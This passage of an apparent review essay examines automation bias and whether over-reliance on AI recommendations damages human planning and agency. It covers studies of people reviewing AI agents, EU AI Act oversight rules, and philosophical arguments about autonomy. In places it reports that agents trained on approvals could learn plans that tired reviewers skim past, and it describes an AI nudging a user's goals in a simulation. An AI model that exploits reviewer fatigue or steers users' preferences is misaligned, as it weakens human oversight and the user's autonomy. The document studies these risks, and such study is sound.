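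The researchers then tested three kinds of summary. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted wrong answers often justified this by saying the agent had followed a reasonable process. The final design put the requirements and assumptions beside the full record, with links to the evidence for each.

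Twelve employees of a large technology firm each judged eight of the agent's answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for the other four. They judged 73% correctly with the old display and 77% with the new one, or 35 and 37 out of 48. The average confidence ratings that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report imply how those answers break down:

| | Old display | New display |
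|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The new display therefore raised *a* slightly and left *b* unchanged. It may have saved time, but with so few participants the saving could be due to chance. People who missed an error were more confident that the answer was right. The display put a green tick beside each requirement that the agent had recorded as met, so if faulty reasoning led the agent to record a requirement as met, people still saw a reassuring tick. Participants could also browse the web and redo the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays that would matter to someone in a hurry.

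### Training, warnings and limits on overrides

Training can let people experience a failure before it matters. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) had 24 people use an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process-control system, and some of them saw the aid fail during training. Those participants later checked its recommendations more thoroughly, though still not completely. Skitka's training explained the errors instead of staging them, and it reduced only errors of commission.

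Feedback may also teach people what to check, as it seems to have done for the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. In an earlier study of 12 people by the same researchers, participants accepted plausible work without evaluating it thoroughly and recognised this only in retrospect, which suggests why people need feedback.

Warning people about system errors takes less effort than training them. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) found that people choosing job candidates checked the applicants' data more thoroughly, and rated their own decisions more highly, if they had first read about possible system errors. Reading that they were responsible for the decision did not have this effect.

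Telling people how a system can fail gives them something to look for, but telling them that they are responsible may only worry them. Accountability might work better if people had to justify their reasoning in detail, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc have proposed testing with Dutch officials. This requirement would take time on every decision, including the many in which the recommendation is good.

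A firm can also allow overrides only where people tend to do better than the software, such as for growing products at the car-parts retailer. This doesn't require anyone to get better at judging recommendations. The limit raises a where people usually reject good recommendations. It also raises b, because some of the blocked overrides would have corrected a mistake, so blocking overrides makes sense only where records or experiments show that the software does better. This approach can't help a new user of an AI agent, who has no record of past overrides to learn from.

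### Proposals for people who review AI agents

Reviewers of AI agents face long records, frequent requests for approval and few visible mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that reviewing agents gradually weakens the skills that reviewing requires, and they propose about two dozen ways to prevent this. Their position paper includes no experiment, but researchers have tested some of the ideas elsewhere, often on simpler tasks.

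| Proposal | Closest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Record your own answer before seeing the agent's | Buçinca and colleagues, on meals | Fewer wrong recommendations followed, but no overall gain |
| Answer a question about the plan's assumptions | Ghosh and colleagues, on writing plans | Better than a what-if question, but not clearly better than no question |
| Use a display that directs attention to likely problems | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, on web searches | No more errors found, and more confidence in the ones missed |
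| Review a batch of work at chosen points | Zhou and colleagues, on simulated agents | 13.5% less time than checking only at the end |
| Plant known errors to see whether reviewers catch them | Anthropic, on coding sessions | Measured how many people missed the error, not whether planting errors makes them more careful |

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, regular practice without AI, and keeping reviewers separate from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved. None of the agent experiments described so far tested them. The measures don't depend on the reviewer's judgement when she is tired, but an organisation has to pay for the extra people and slower work.

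Planting errors, as proposed, would give an organisation a direct estimate of b. The estimate would need many planted errors to be useful, since a reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 27% to 73%. The organisation would also need to count the good work that reviewers reject, because otherwise someone who rejects everything would get the best score.

Other signals are harder to interpret. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi suggest watching for reviewers who spend less time on each approval or disagree with the agent less often. Either change might mean the reviewer has stopped paying attention, or the agent has improved. They acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may try to improve their numbers instead of reviewing well.

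They also warn of a feedback loop. Developers who train agents on users' approvals will reward whatever gets approved, including confident, simplified plans that a tired reviewer can skim. Such training could make bad plans harder to spot even as approval rates rise. They argue that this could happen but do not measure it in a deployed agent.

### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used to select job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it, and remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the article calls automation bias.

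These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

The experiments only partly support making people aware of automation bias as a remedy. In Kupfer and colleagues' experiment, a warning made people check more, but Skitka's students still followed many wrong directives after training that explained the problem. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, Article 14 also requires two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Skitka found no benefit from adding a second person, but her pairs worked side by side, and two people who check independently may catch more errors.

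Article 14 mentions over-reliance but has no matching clause on rejecting good recommendations. A provider could arguably satisfy the clause on automation bias with a warning that makes people distrust everything the system recommends. They would then make worse plans whenever the system plans better than they do.

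## Whether these errors are failures of planning

Swarup's one reason for counting automation bias and selective adherence as damage to planning is that both lead to worse plans. But a plan can be bad even when the planning was sound, because the planner was misinformed or had only bad options. Worse plans are therefore not enough to show damage to planning, though they may seem enough on the definition Swarup takes from Bratman, under which a person who can't make effective plans for her own goals has less autonomous agency.

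The flight to San Antonio illustrates what Swarup seems to have in mind. Some of the pilots who took the computer's eastern route said afterwards that the western one was better. Their goals had not changed, and unless they learned something new in the debriefing, they could have reached the better plan from what they already knew.

This suggests testing whether a person, with her goals and beliefs held fixed, could have found a better plan by generating more options, comparing them properly or reconsidering her choice. If she could have, her planning failed, but if her plan was the best one her beliefs supported, the fault lies in the beliefs. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because a planner with a false belief about her software needs better information, while one who never compared two routes needs a reason to compare them.

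### False beliefs

A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may plan well from a false premise, so her error belongs under damaged beliefs (A5) on Swarup's list. He includes in A5 anything that weakens people's ability to tell good information from bad, which is close to a description of automation bias. His own definition is therefore a reason to put the bias under A5 instead of A2.

The students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid's reliability and still obeyed most of its wrong directives, so a false belief about the aid doesn't explain what they did. Their low estimate should have made them check the aid more often than an accurate one would have.

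The students did have false beliefs about the simulated flight. A student who obeys a directive without looking at the gauge thinks the gauge is in the red zone, and pressing the button is the right response to that. So the disagreement is about whether deciding what to look at is part of planning. In the simulator it arguably was, because every glance at the gauges took attention away from the joystick task. Bratman's theory is about agents whose limited time and attention keep them from thinking everything through, and the same limits keep them from checking everything. Swarup notes that the theory does not usually cover how people perceive and reason, and he thinks it should. If it did, many cases of automation bias would belong to both A2 and A5.

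### A good policy that fails in one case

In Angelova and colleagues' study, many bail judges did worse than the algorithm. Suppose one of them decides to follow the algorithm in every case. Some of the people she releases will commit crimes, and in some of those cases the file will have contained a hint that the algorithm was wrong. An observer who saw only these errors could call them automation bias. But her decisions have improved overall, so it would be odd to say that her planning has failed.

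Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational when a system is reliably much better than people at a task they can't check, but they deny that a good record justifies deferring every time. In their example, a loan officer thinks an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. An AI system labels her high-risk. The officer knows the system's data include too few people with this kind of income, but he defers because it has usually been right. He mistakenly relies on the system's average accuracy for an applicant he knows is atypical.

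A numerical example shows how useful such an exception can be. Suppose an aid is wrong 2% of the time, and a warning sign accompanies half of its bad recommendations and 5% of its good ones. The chance that a recommendation is bad is then about 17% (0.01/0.059) when the sign is present and about 1% when it is absent. Someone who checks only when she sees the sign checks about six recommendations in 100, and on average those include half of the bad ones. Accepting everything therefore isn't her best policy, even if it is better than using her own judgement throughout.

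Making exceptions to an algorithm's recommendations helps only people who can recognise when an exception is warranted. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little. Until such a judge learns which facts matter, always following the algorithm may be her best policy, even though it will sometimes lead to errors. Her planning is more at fault when she overrides the algorithm than when she makes an error by following it.

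### Delegation and settled plans

Bratman's theory also gives a reason for not checking recommendations. People with limited time have to settle questions and leave them settled, and Bratman judged a habit of not reconsidering by how well it serves a person over time, rather than by one result. This reasoning strictly covers only plans a person has already made, which excludes a new recommendation but includes an earlier decision to let software handle a certain kind of choice. Someone who reconsidered that decision at every recommendation would lose most of the time she hoped to save.

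Danaher, in *Towards an Ethics of AI Assistants*, calls it algorithmic outsourcing when people use a digital assistant for tasks such as planning and scheduling. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, argues that a person who hands a task to an AI system keeps her autonomy, provided that she does so voluntarily and knows what she is agreeing to. Prunkl gives the example of Sarah, who is busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose whatever he wants. Sarah keeps her autonomy because nobody forced her to ask him or to eat what he buys. Depending on the system afterwards doesn't change this, because people already depend on electricity and on one another without losing their autonomy.

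Delegation can be good planning. When the computer fired on schedule unless the drone operators objected, they were free to revise routes. But a plan to delegate has to include some way of reconsidering the decision. These operators relied on messages cancelling targets, and when they missed one, the computer carried out a plan that no longer served their goals. This would be a failure of planning if they had time to respond. However, operators who had to fire every weapon themselves made the most errors of this kind, so it is hard to blame the delegation.

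Prunkl's condition that people know what they are agreeing to is harder to meet with a language model agent. According to *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), having the final say over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself give a person control over the action that follows. Many of He and colleagues' participants trusted a plan to buy euros and then sell dollars, but the agent made only the first trade, so they had approved something other than what it was going to do. Their decision to use an agent for a routine errand could still have been sensible.

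### When the planner gets what she wants

Selective adherence can serve the planner's goals while harming other people. A Dutch tax official who accepted fraud scores more readily for immigrant families might still have met her office's targets. If meeting them was her goal, her plan worked, and the objection is that she treated the families unjustly.

The best reply is that officials usually have other goals too. If this official also wanted to find real fraud and treat similar families alike, she failed by her own standards, even though nobody in her office noticed. No known evidence from the scandal shows how individual officials ranked these goals. Zara's managers are a clearer case, because their selective adherence to recommended prices probably reduced the revenue that their own bonuses depended on. Selective adherence can therefore be a failure of planning when it comes from a work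 habit, whereas it might be mainly a wrong to others when it comes from a stereotype.

Swarup's scheme describes the harm better when applied to the families. The repayment demands ruined plans the families had already made (A1) and left many of them with only bad options (A6). The officials' errors damaged people's agency, but much of that damage fell on people who had no say in whether to follow the algorithm.

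Some philosophers think that relying on an algorithm can wrong people even when the algorithm is right. Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that people such as judges and doctors have obligations to those they decide about, and that outsourcing high-stakes decisions to AI risks degrading the dignity of both sides, even if the AI always agrees with human experts. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly argue that in high-stakes decisions it isn't enough that the system is usually right, because the person affected is owed reasons specific to their case. A Dutch official who could point only to a score could not give such reasons.

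These arguments would still apply if every plan were perfect, so they can't show that planning has failed. They also have to be weighed against accuracy. If a judge thinks carefully but wrongly keeps a defendant in jail, the defendant may care little that a human made the decision.

Officials can also defer to a tool to protect themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted that risk-assessment tools were reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced their own professional risk. Jovchevski and colleagues don't count this as automation bias. Judged by the person's own goals, it may even be successful planning.

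### Weak and strong automation bias

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak from strong automation bias, drawing on two explanations of why people follow bad advice. The weak form arises when people save effort by relying on the computer's answer instead of looking for themselves. The strong form, in which people know of contrary evidence and defer to the computer anyway, can arise when they trust it too much. In both forms, someone with the expertise their role requires must be able to recognise that the evidence contradicts the advice.

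Weak automation bias fits the description of a planning failure fairly well, since the person skips a step she could have taken. Strong automation bias is harder to classify. Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate it with an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 trained pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in samples. In 67 of 560 estimates made with AI advice, the experts dropped their own assessment and adopted the AI's. This made 29 estimates more accurate, but in the other 38 the experts replaced a correct assessment with wrong advice. Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38, about 7% of the total, as strong automation bias.

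A sceptic could argue that the experts were unsure and reasonably trusted the AI more than themselves. Jovchevski and colleagues reply that trust is miscalibrated when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however unsure the person feels. They are right, but 38 bad switches alone can't show that these experts trusted the AI too much, because a sensible policy of deferring also produces some bad outcomes. It is more informative to compare them with the 29 good switches. If switching were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time, so the experts seem to have gained nothing by deferring, without clearly losing anything.

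Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found better evidence that people defer against their own judgement. In their cooperation game, participants first judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought it very unlikely, 6% of the control group chose to cooperate, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. Whether following the advice was a mistake still depends on how good it was.

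Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias interferes with autonomous agency, and they offer three versions of the argument:

- **Inconsistency.** A radiologist sees two well-known warning signs of cancer and judges that a lung nodule is probably not benign, but discharges the patient because the system classifies it as benign. He acts against his own judgement, and on many accounts of autonomy people don't govern themselves if their actions rest on beliefs they could easily see are incompatible. The argument fails if he is unsure and trusts the system more than himself, because discharging the patient then follows from what he believes.
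- **Failure to revise beliefs.** Autonomy also requires the ability to change one's beliefs in response to evidence. Someone who repeatedly gives up correct judgements for wrong advice, without coming to trust the system less, may not be using that ability. One error is not enough to show this.
- **Loss of standing.** On some accounts, people act autonomously only if they regard themselves as entitled to decide. An organisation can weaken this attitude by demanding a lengthy justification for every departure from the software, or by giving staff so little practice that they stop trusting themselves.

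Some of the pilots who shut down an engine over a false fire message may have acted consistently, even though they later said that such a message was not enough by itself to justify a shutdown. Pilots sometimes "remember" cues that were never there, and one who thought he had seen other signs of fire would not have believed he was relying on the message alone.

The autonomy argument also raises a problem for Swarup's claim. The pathology experts whose estimates improved gave up their own assessments just as the others did. If deferring against one's own judgement reduces autonomy, it did so in those 29 cases too, although the results were better. Strong automation bias may therefore reduce a person's control over her plan without making the plan worse. Swarup's definition of agency requires both control and effective plans, but his A2 covers only effective plans.

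### Could AI that gives good advice deplete agency?

Some researchers argue that people could lose agency even to AI systems that do exactly what those people intend. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, a post on the forum LessWrong that summarises a longer paper, defines agency as the ability to select goals that serve one's future well-being, free from domination by others and with the means to achieve them. These researchers worry that an AI system changes people's intentions while helping to fulfil them.

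The post describes a simulation of this, in which a person repeatedly chose among four actions with the same long-term reward, while the value of each action drifted at random. An AI worked out the best action and nudged its value upwards, with 1/200 of the force of the random changes. Over 10,000 steps, the person came to choose one action almost exclusively, but total reward was much higher than without the AI, so by that measure the person's plans had improved. On Swarup's list, this belongs under A3, the steering of goals, where he also puts the loss of control to AI.

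The proposed solution is to score agency separately from reward. Each of a person's goals contributes some amount to her agency. If an action reduces a goal's contribution, the formula multiplies what remains by a penalty. Suppose three goals contribute 5, 3 and 2, and an AI's action changes these to 9, 3 and 1. The plain total rises from 10 to 13, which hides the loss to the third goal. Multiplying that goal's remaining 1 by a penalty of −10 brings the score to 9 + 3 − 10 = 2. But if the action wipes out the third goal, the penalty multiplies zero and the score is 12. As written, the formula gives a higher score for destroying a goal than for weakening it. A penalty on the size of the loss would avoid this flaw.

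A commenter on the post objected that wanting choices is a human value, so an AI that learned human values would preserve them. An author replied that a system weighing many values will trade agency away unless it gives agency priority, and that human values are too flexible to set a limit. The simulation can't settle this, because the simulated person had no preference for keeping options open. *Position* (2024), a later version of the paper, states more cautiously in its abstract that agency "may need to be" optimised separately.

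Refusing help also has drawbacks. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) weighs the risk of losing autonomy to AI against the risk of losing agency in a world too complex to manage alone, and concludes that "agency without autonomy is empty, and autonomy without agency is impotent." Prunkl's argument about delegation also counts against the idea that handing over tasks in itself reduces agency, though the argument is weaker if the system changes what people want to delegate.

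Many of the Zara managers kept applying their old pricing rule, which is modest evidence against an automatic drift towards the software's choices. But their software wasn't designed to change their preferences, and nobody measured whether they considered fewer options over time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that deciding when delegation becomes harmful requires studying its effects on users over time. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well AI assistants support human agency, calls for randomised trials, and its results suggest a tension between training assistants to follow instructions and supporting their users' agency.

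A loss of autonomy within one occupation may be easier to measure. *Autonomy by design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) examines how decision-support systems affect people's capacity to govern their own actions within a field of skill or expertise. A doctor could lose this capacity at work while remaining fully in charge of the rest of her life. A researcher could look for the loss by having the doctor plan some treatments without the system.

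### Which cases fit best

The errors on the San Antonio flight and those of the drone operators using the active design best fit the description of a planning failure. Under heavy load, these operators stopped allowing for the unreliability of distant predictions, so they knew enough to make a better plan but did not use that knowledge. The main reason for doubt is that only three people used that design.

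The Zara managers' pricing decisions were failures of planning if their only goal was revenue. If they also wanted fewer prices to manage, a manager who marked several garments down to the same price may have given up some revenue to save herself work, which could be a reasonable plan.

The health workers in Nigeria are a weaker example of planning failure. They had already made their own plans, but they had difficulty telling which of the model's suggestions suited the patient. Much of that depends on medical knowledge, which better planning could not supply. The Dutch officials are the weakest example, because the clearest harm was to other people's goals.

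The users who missed the second currency trade could belong in either group. Those who remembered that the agent performs one action per main step when they approved the plan failed to work out the plan's consequences. Those who had forgotten this rule acted on a false belief about the agent. A researcher could tell them apart by asking users, just before they approved the plan, how many trades the agent would make.
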